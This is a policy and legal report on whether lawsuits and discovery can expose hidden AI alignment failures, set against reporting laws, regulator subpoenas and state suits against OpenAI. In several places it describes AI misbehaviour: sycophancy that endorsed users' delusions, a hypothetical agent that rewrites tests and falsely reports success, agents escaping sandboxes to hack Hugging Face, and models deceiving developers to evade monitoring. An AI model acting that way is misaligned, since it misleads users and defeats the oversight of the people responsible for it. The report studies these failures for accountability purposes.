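# Can private lawsuits uncover AI alignment failures that regulators miss?

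## What is a hidden alignment failure, and what is a private lawsuit?

An alignment failure is behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that goes against what its developer or user intended and results from the system's training, not from a user's misuse. Some of these failures become public within days, but others stay hidden because the developer holds most of the evidence: records of users' conversations, test results, and staff messages about the failures. A private lawsuit is a court claim brought by a person, company or association rather than by a public enforcer, meaning a regulator or attorney general who investigates or sues on behalf of the state. Private suits are relevant to hidden failures because an American court can order a company to give its internal documents to the people suing it. It is less clear how often this uncovers something public enforcers have missed,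 or whether the prospect of a suit makes developers more careful.

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had a well-documented alignment failure in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised almost any idea they put to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports of the chatbot supporting "outright delusions". For example, it might have agreed with a user who believed that strangers were sending him coded messages. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that misleads or harms them.

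The cause lay in training, in which developers have a model write answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

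AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or editing files, fail differently. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software and forbids it to change the tests that check whether the software works. The agent cannot find the fault, so it rewrites the tests until the broken software passes, then reports success. Training that rewarded passing tests could produce this behaviour, though nobody wanted it.

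The definition excludes misuse, such as a user tricking a chatbot into helping with a crime. It also excludes behaviour that a company chose. If a developer made its chatbot flattering to keep people talking, a lawsuit might well expose that, but it would be a business decision rather than an alignment failure. In the case of GPT-4o, OpenAI has at least stated its intention in writing. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

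### Scattered, undisclosed and unnoticed failures

A scattered failure is one that many users encounter separately, so nobody outside the company sees the pattern. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a million encountered some harmful behaviour in a given week, 500 people would each have one strange conversation and no way to know of the other 499. An outsider would need to collect many such conversations and have some idea of how common they are, because among hundreds of millions of users a few alarming stories could have other explanations.

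The April update was easy to detect because it changed the chatbot's manner for everyone at once. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. A failure that appears only in very long conversations, or only with people in distress, would probably be much harder to detect.

An undisclosed failure is one that the developer knows about but has not made public. Because the developer has already recognised the problem, an outsider needs a document that records it or a person who will talk about it. A leak, a whistleblower or a legal order can provide these.

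An unnoticed failure is one that nobody, including the developer, has recognised. No memo describes it, so even a complete set of the company's correspondence might not reveal it. To find one, an outsider would need conversation logs or access to the model itself, the skill to analyse them, and some reason to look.

"Scattered" describes what users can see, while "undisclosed" and "unnoticed" describe what the developer knows, so one failure can be both scattered and undisclosed. The line between undisclosed and unnoticed is not always sharp. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the checks it did run looked good. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. Before the launch, the failure was unnoticed in the sense that nobody had identified it, but signs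 of it already existed inside the company. Lawyers tend to look for such signs because many claims depend on what a company knew or should have known.

### The stages of an American civil suit

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, and asks for money or an order to stop the harmful conduct, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. In federal cases, the public can read the complaint and nearly all related filings, except those under seal, through an online system called PACER, according to U.S. Courts. The claims in a complaint are unproven allegations. They usually reflect what the plaintiff already knew or suspected, because the plaintiff writes the complaint before seeing the company's files.

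The defendant often replies with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts. It asks the judge to end the case on the ground that the complaint, even if every fact alleged in it were true, does not describe a wrong for which the law gives a remedy. A plaintiff who survives the motion can continue the case but has not yet proved anything.

Discovery comes next, though in some cases it starts earlier. At this stage each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. Witnesses may have to give a deposition, in which lawyers question them before trial and a court reporter records every word. The material goes to the opposing side but does not automatically become public, and the court can issue a protective order restricting who may see it.

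Plaintiffs who want to sue on behalf of a group must also ask the judge to certify a class. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) lists the federal tests. The group must be too large for everyone to join the suit (more than 40 members is generally enough), its members must share a central question of law or fact, and the named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the group and no serious conflict with its other members. In most suits for money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving the dispute.

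Some chatbot failures meet these tests more easily than others. Subscribers who say they paid for a product that did not work as advertised have much the same claim. People who say that a chatbot damaged their mental health had different conversations, histories and injuries, and a judge may well find that the individual questions outweigh the shared ones. Federal courts also cannot award damages to class members who have suffered no "concrete injury", so users have little to sue over there if an agent broke its rules but, by luck, did no harm.

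The parties can settle at any point, and the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process* notes that very few cases go to trial. At trial, the plaintiff must show that his account is more likely true than not. Most class actions also settle, but a judge must first approve the terms as "fair, reasonable, and adequate". If a case settles before discovery, the public record may contain little about the AI system beyond the allegations.

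### Suing as a group, and who pays

Collective redress is any procedure for deciding many people's claims together. The best-known form is the American class action, in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. The result binds all of them, except that in the usual suit for money they can opt out. People can belong to the class without knowing they have a claim, so class actions suit failures whose harm is spread across many people, at least where the individual losses are small and similar.

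In a coordinated proceeding, the suits stay separate, but one judge handles them before trial, with shared discovery. The California suits over GPT-4o are now coordinated this way. The Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* reports that the state's Judicial Council brought together cases from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, in San Francisco Superior Court. All allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury.

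England and Wales have no general equivalent of the American class action. The usual vehicle is a group litigation order, which *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998) define as an order for managing claims with "common or related issues of fact or law". Claimants must opt in by putting their names on a register. Shortland and Allen (2026), in *Class, Collective, and Representative Actions*, point out that one person's claim does not pause the time limit for others, so a user who learns of a failure late may no longer be able to sue.

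Opt-out claims are possible in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, but Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, stresses that they must concern competition law. Shortland and Allen describe another route, in which a single claimant in the High Court may represent everyone with the "same interest" without their joining the claim. The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Lloyd v Google* limits this route, because damages must normally reflect each person's own loss. A claimant can still ask for a declaration that the company broke the law and leave individuals to seek money afterwards. The government has asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to consider a class action for consumers. The commission invited first responses until 30 October 2026.

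The European Union's version is the representative action, which an approved organisation brings on behalf of consumers. The European Commission's *Representative Actions Directive* explains that the consumers are not claimants themselves. Each member state decides whether they must opt in to a claim for compensation or may opt out. The governing law, *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), covers breaches of listed EU rules, including those on defective products, unfair commercial practices and data protection. An organisation that seeks only an order to stop a practice need not prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. This could matter for hidden failures, because a European consumer group could in principle act against an unlawful practice before it had found any victims, which an American class seeking damages in federal court could not do.

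The rules on money differ as much as the rules on membership.

| Procedure | Who usually pays for the claimants' side | Who pays the winner's legal costs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American class action or coordinated proceeding | Lawyers, for a share of any recovery; sometimes an outside funder or a charity | Normally each side pays its own lawyers | Congressional Research Service, on class lawyers' fees |
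| English group litigation | Lawyers who charge only if they win, or an outside funder, often with insurance against the other side's costs | Generally the loser; claimants split shared costs equally unless the court orders otherwise | Shortland and Allen |
| European representative action | The approved organisation, with help from public money, small entry fees or, where national law allows, an outside funder | The loser, but individual consumers normally pay nothing | European Union |

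Lawyers in American class actions typically work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the recovery, and get nothing if they lose. This makes it worthwhile to sue over a wrong that cost each victim a few dollars. The Congressional Research Service describes well-known drawbacks: a company facing enormous potential damages may settle even a weak claim, and lawyers may accept a deal that pays their fees but does little for the class. Lawyers may also have little reason to hold out for the release of documents, since publicity earns them no fee.

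Litigation funding, in which an outside investor pays a suit's costs in return for a share of any recovery, matters more where a losing claimant must pay the other side's costs. Its legal status in England has been uncertain since 2023, when the Supreme Court held in *PACCAR* that agreements giving a funder a percentage of the damages can fall under rules written for lawyers' fees, and that courts cannot enforce agreements that break those rules. The government has promised to reverse the effect of the ruling, but *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits* (Rose, 2026) reported in September that it had set no date. In the debate the article covered, the minister conceded that such funding is "often the only option" for group and consumer claims.

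The European directive restricts investors more tightly. Funders may not unduly influence an organisation's decisions in ways that harm consumers or back suits against their own competitors, and an organisation that sues across borders must be non-profit. These rules will probably lead to fewer suits driven by the size of the possible award, but also to fewer suits where consumer organisations are short of money.

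### Revealing first, adding detail and deterring

The claim that lawsuits expose misconduct can mean either that the public and its enforcers first learn of a failure from a suit's complaint or discovery, or that a suit adds detail to a failure already known. A separate claim is that the prospect of suits deters companies from letting such failures happen, which could be true even if no suit ever revealed anything.

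Whether a suit was the first to reveal a failure depends largely on dates. OpenAI publicly described the sycophantic update on 2 May 2025, after users had complained about it, so a later suit over GPT-4o cannot have been the first to reveal that episode. Such a suit could still add a good deal, because OpenAI's account leaves out what the uneasy testers wrote and who overruled them, and discovery might reveal both. To judge the value of such detail, we have to compare the court record with what was already public and ask whether the difference would have changed what a regulator or a user did.

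Deterrence is harder to observe, because it consists of failures that did not happen. No single case can establish it, so researchers have to compare companies or periods under a greater threat of suits with those under less. The Congressional Research Service and the European Commission both list deterrence as a possible benefit of collective suits, but neither measures it.

Whether a lawsuit can uncover a failure also depends on why the failure is hidden. If the evidence is scattered among many people, lawyers who take on clients with similar stories may piece it together before they file. If the company knows about the failure but has not disclosed it, discovery is well suited to exposing it, provided the case survives to that stage. Lawsuits are least likely to uncover a failure that nobody has noticed, because someone must suspect a harm before suing, and the plaintiffs' experts would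 then have to find in the company's data what its own staff had missed. Fear of liability might still help expose such a failure if it led developers to test for problems that nobody had yet reported.

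## What can regulators see of AI systems, and what can they miss?

Some laws now require AI developers to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission's enforcement powers over AI models followed in August. Ten American states also sued OpenAI between June and November. But the reporting duties mostly apply only to incidents involving death, serious injury or very large losses, so developers don't have to report much of the misbehaviour that can occur. Where no duty applies, a public enforcer has to ask for information, and it usually asks because a journalist, a whistleblower, an injured user or the company itself has given it a reason.

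### When a developer must report

California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful kind, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term mostly covers actual harm. A California Assembly committee analysis lists death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as well as harm from a "catastrophic risk". Under the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

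A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This is the part of the law closest to a pure alignment failure, but it applies only when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Scattered failures mostly fall below these thresholds. If a chatbot encourages delusions in thousands of users, and each loses sleep, money or a job, no single incident comes near 50 serious injuries. The law has no way to add up harms from separate conversations. A suicide after months of flattering conversation is harder to classify, because the developer would have to decide whether the chatbot caused the death and whether flattery counts as "loss of control".

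Whether regulators learn of an undisclosed failure depends largely on the developer's honesty and on how it reads the definitions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage their own risks while government bodies check their claims. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, had already argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A failure the developer hasn't noticed also goes unreported, because the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

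The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state emergency official told legislators at a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, though this is debatable because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

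The law requires some disclosures that outsiders can check. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports another complaint, made in September by the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one on "loss of control". Anyone can compare a company's promises with what it has published. The comparison can show that an assessment is missing, but not how the model behaves.

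New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. A developer must report whenever it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This gives developers less room to wait for certainty, though the duty to report still depends on what the developer believes. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, and each report must explain why the event qualifies. The text of the act describes reporting as a way to watch for dangerous capabilities as they emerge, so everyday harm to users was probably not the main target.

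The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. One death or serious harm to one person's health counts, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. Serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights also count. A user's breakdown after weeks of talking to a sycophantic chatbot might therefore qualify, but the developer would first have to learn of it and accept that the chatbot contributed. A failure that did modest harm to each of a million people would probably still go unreported.

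Most of these reports are not public. In California they go to the state, and only staff who need to know may see those about a developer's internal use of its models, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the RAISE Act, unlike most comparable frameworks, does not protect them.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Can private parties sue over a breach? | Source |
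|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another safety agency | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, the attorney general enforces it | Counsel Stack; O’Melveny |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, the attorney general enforces it | New York State Senate; IRMI |
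| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines by severity | Approved organisations can bring representative actions on behalf of consumers | Text of the AI Act; CSIS on the code |

The Hugging Face break-in led to calls for California to require more of AI developers. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed, but that their cost could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Monitoring could reveal some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, which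 a reporting deadline cannot do. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### What enforcers can demand

Unlike a private plaintiff, a public enforcer can ask for a company's files before suing. This is a large advantage when a failure has not yet hurt anyone, or when the victims do not know that a chatbot misled them.

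Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had some of the strongest powers to examine AI models. Under the AI Act, it can require documents from providers of general-purpose models, and it can test a model if the documents leave doubt about compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Testing is particularly useful for finding unnoticed failures, because the Commission's experts might look for behaviour that the developer never thought to check.

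So far the Commission's known inquiries have followed the companies' own disclosures. The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. By then both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the escapes fall outside the AI Act because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

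The United States has no general federal law requiring developers to report alignment failures. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Access would be tied to a planned release, so testers could catch a failure before any customer encounters it. They would probably miss a failure that appears only after weeks of conversation, and they would get access too late to catch one when it happens during earlier internal testing.

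The framework may be less voluntary than its name suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Outsiders cannot easily judge what the tests find. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials would not release details.

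The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can use subpoenas to compel companies to produce documents or testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

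Such an inquiry is well suited to finding failures that a company knows about but hasn't disclosed, because executives have to answer questions about what they knew. It can find failures scattered across many users' conversations only if the FTC asks for those conversations or the company's analysis of them. It can find failures nobody has noticed only if someone then studies the data. Companies' answers are generally confidential, so the public may learn little unless the FTC brings a case.

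State attorneys general can issue subpoenas too. According to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), New York's attorney general served one on OpenAI on 12 June for a coalition of 42 states. After the Hugging Face break-in, Iowa led 15 states in a public demand for answers from OpenAI, announced on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter to the company (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware, which suggests that the states knew little at that point beyond what the press had reported. Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

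The power to compel disclosure matters here because OpenAI's voluntary disclosure had left an obvious gap. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the break-in. But according to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, and they could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities as early as May. An enforcer does not have to accept such terms, but it does have to use its powers. The American car-safety regulator had similar powers when it missed defects that lawsuits later exposed.

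### What the states have alleged, and how they know

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. The Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

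Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida had announced a subpoena in April, after a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. Even so, the complaint's account of OpenAI and its marketing relies heavily on public material: the company's own posts, news articles, and a New Yorker investigation based on more than a hundred interviews. The complaint also cites a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, the kind of evidence needed to detect a failure scattered across many chats. The review found wild conspiracy claims.

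Florida's complaint quotes diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that had become public weeks earlier at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. This shows that private litigation can give a public enforcer a company's candid papers. But the entries are about making money, not about how a model behaved, so they did not reveal an alignment failure.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, above all to children. They rely partly on whistleblowers and other insiders, who indicated that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. They cite OpenAI's admissions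 after the Hugging Face break-in to support their claims about agents that commit computer crimes or deceive users. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so its case covers conduct inside the company as well as the products it sold.

Some of this may not concern alignment failures. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable to make people trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If so, the flattery was a business decision, whereas OpenAI attributed the April 2025 episode to a training mistake. The states may be able to get training records and staff messages through discovery, which could help show which explanation is right. OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. Some of the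 states also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

Private complaints drew California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, into the issue of chatbot harms. In September 2025, he and OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta said at the time that he was encouraged by the company's response.

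By 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General was suing OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It claims that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards, though it knew the models were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant found liable.

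The most important new figure in California's complaint came from OpenAI, which allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the office got this information by asking for it, without needing an injured plaintiff, even though SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report it. But the count alone does not show what the agents did, how much harm they caused or who inside the company knew.

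Bonta apparently learned little more from his subpoenas. The state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew of. OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. It also said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. Now that he has sued, Bonta can use discovery as a private plaintiff would, and a judge can decide what OpenAI may withhold.

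## How can a lawsuit extract information that a regulator does not have?

Unlike most regulators, private plaintiffs usually have to sue before they can demand a company's files. But they start with a particular failure to ask about, and often a record of the conversation where it happened, and their lawyers may earn nothing unless they prove the claim.

### Why suits might find what regulators miss

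In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four considerations that determine when the threat of lawsuits controls risk better than regulation does: whether companies or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability, meaning a duty to pay for harm after it happens, has an advantage over regulation when companies know more about their products than regulators do. A regulator who doesn't understand a product will write poor rules for it, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows to prevent it. AI developers know far more about their models than governments do, so on this point liability looks attractive.

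The chance of escaping suit, however, weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of harm. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would run the test. If it expected to pay for only a fifth, or $8 million, it would save money by skipping the test. In general, a developer that cares only about money takes a precaution when the cost is less than p × H, where H is the harm prevented and p is the share of that harm it expects to pay for. When failures are scattered, p is small because users who don't know that a chatbot misled them do not sue.

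*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability deters companies less when they may avoid being sued or be unable to pay full damages.

Companies can also withhold information from regulators. Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argued that tort suits (claims for harm caused by a wrongful act) are sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge a product's safety. Her argument applies well to failures that a company knows about and has not disclosed, but not to failures the company has not noticed.

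Lawsuits can extract concealed information through discovery, which *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano, 2020) calls an "outsourced version" of administrative regulation. American law often relies on private plaintiffs to enforce a statute, and discovery lets them demand information much as an agency does with a subpoena. Since 1970, federal plaintiffs have been able to request documents without first asking a judge. The company has to object if it wants to withhold something, and it normally pays for the search.

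Outsourcing investigation to private plaintiffs greatly increases the number of investigators. According to Zambrano, private plaintiffs bring 98% of the suits under the main federal law against job discrimination, while the Department of Labor investigates fewer than 1% of the employers covered by the wage-and-hour law each year. He also points to France, which has strong laws against discrimination but lacks American-style discovery and enforces those laws far less.

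Agencies still have more freedom to explore than private plaintiffs do. Courts let them investigate out of little more than "official curiosity", and a newspaper article can be enough to prompt an inquiry. A private plaintiff must connect each request to a claim or defence in the case. Someone suing over a chatbot's flattery can ask for documents about flattery but can't make the developer look for other problems with the model, which a regulator might be able to do.

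Critics of discovery mostly object to its cost. Because the company pays to produce the documents, a plaintiff can make a weak case so expensive to defend that the company settles. The federal judge Thomas Hardiman has said that if he had absolute power, he would abolish discovery in cases worth less than $500,000.

The studies Zambrano reviewed suggest that discovery is rarely very expensive. More than half of civil cases involve little or no discovery, and the median cost of discovery to defendants is 3.3% of the amount at stake. Fewer than 5% of cases have high discovery costs, but in those cases the costs can reach 32% or more of the amount at stake. A suit that demands an AI developer's training records and millions of conversations would probably be one of the expensive ones.

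Zambrano replies that the fair comparison is with an agency's investigation, which can also be costly. In one labour case, a court enforced an agency's subpoenas against McDonald's for 160,000 pages. Complying would allegedly cost over $1 million, although the company could not have been liable for more than $50,000. He adds that discovery can be useful even when the plaintiff loses. Disney's shareholders lost a suit over a $140 million payment to a departing executive, but the documents disclosed in the suit led Disney and some of its competitors to reform how their boards worked.

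Zambrano's theory fits AI suits only partly, because it justifies private investigation on the ground that Congress chose to rely on it. He says that tort claims, which rest mostly on state law, need a separate justification, though discovery may have much the same effects there. The California suits over GPT-4o, which allege a defective product, mainly involve tort claims.

### What a plaintiff can ask an AI developer for

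Besides requesting documents and questioning witnesses, a plaintiff in federal court can ask the company to admit or deny specific facts and require it to choose a representative to testify on a list of topics. The representative must give the information reasonably available to the whole company, and can't simply answer that another department handled the matter. State courts have similar tools.

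Suppose a man spends ten weeks telling a chatbot about a battery he is building in his garage. The chatbot tells him the battery will transform the industry and encourages him to quit his job. He spends his savings on it, has a breakdown and ends up in hospital. He sues the developer, alleging that the chatbot was defective and that the company knew it flattered users. His copy of the conversation shows what the chatbot told him, but not whether it treated anyone else the same way or what the company knew.

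| What his lawyers request | What it could establish | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| His full chat logs, with the model version and hidden instructions behind each answer | Which model flattered him, and under what settings | The instructions are a trade secret |
| A random sample of other users' chat logs | How common this kind of flattery was | Other users' privacy; most of the conversations are irrelevant |
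| Moderation flags, the marks that automatic filters put on worrying messages | Whether the company's systems detected his distress, and whether anyone acted | Revealing how the filters work would help people evade them |
| Evaluation results from before and after the launch | Whether the company tested for flattery, and what it found | Trade secrets; tests of other models are irrelevant |
| Launch-review messages | Who had concerns, and who approved the release | Some messages contain legal advice; the search is too broad |
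| Training and reward data, including users' ratings | Why the model learned to flatter | Trade secrets; the volume of data; the privacy of users who gave ratings |
| Stored versions of the model | Whether an earlier version would have answered differently | Someone could steal the model; running an old version is expensive |
| Testing by the plaintiff's experts | How much the update increased flattery | A laboratory test cannot recreate ten weeks of conversation |

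Other users' logs would help show whether the man's experience was unusual. If experts drew 100,000 conversations at random and found that the chatbot had endorsed an obvious delusion in 50, they could estimate that the true rate was between about 37 and 66 per 100,000. At 50 per 100,000, the chatbot would endorse an obvious delusion in half a million of every billion conversations.

However, a sample of separate conversations could miss delusions that build up over weeks. The lawyers might do better to sample users and ask for everything each one had written, but that would be a much greater invasion of privacy. Those records would also be harder to anonymize, because people reveal more about themselves over months than in a single chat.

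Evaluation results and messages about the launch are the best evidence of what a company knew. If the developer never tested for flattery, the lawyers can ask it to admit that. If testers complained, the lawyers can request their notes, question the manager who received them, and ask for any documents the manager mentions. A regulator with subpoena power could do the same, but it would not learn of this evidence from a standard incident report.

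Training and reward data could help show whether the flattery was an alignment failure or a business decision, but the man's lawyers may not need to find out. In many product claims, a plaintiff can win by proving that the product was defective and injured him, whatever the company intended. The lawyers would have more reason to investigate if they wanted punitive damages, which generally depend on the company's state of mind.

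Experts could test what the update changed by sending the man's messages to stored copies of the version he used and the one before it. They would send each message many times because a chatbot's answers vary. If the older version praised the battery in 10% of its answers and the newer one in 60%, that would be strong evidence that the update increased flattery. The experts would also need the model's hidden instructions and anything it had stored about the man. A judge worried about theft could have the developer run the tests on its own computers while the experts watched.

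Experts with access to both logs and models could notice a failure the developer had missed. But the lawyers pay these experts to prove a particular claim, and the judge may reject requests that go beyond that claim.

### What OpenAI has had to hand over

Judges have already ruled on several of these objections in copyright suits against OpenAI. The suits are about the material OpenAI used to train its models, but the plaintiffs have sought much of the evidence that a sycophancy case would need. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the litigation to separate suits, including one by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and one by The New York Times that December. In April 2025 a dozen cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery disputes, and Stein can overrule her.

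The news organisations asked for ChatGPT logs in May 2024. When OpenAI (2025) later objected to producing them, it explained that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details, such as the date, can be searched. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to unpack billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million.

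OpenAI wanted to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those related to the plaintiffs' work. The news organisations and their expert had estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or roughly 200 to 1,200 conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. She found that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' work were relevant to OpenAI's defences.

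OpenAI called this "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" ever ordered by a federal trial court. It argued that removing names and contact details would still leave accounts of people's finances or immigration problems. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that he considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls were secretly recorded, because users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI. He also thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected users enough.

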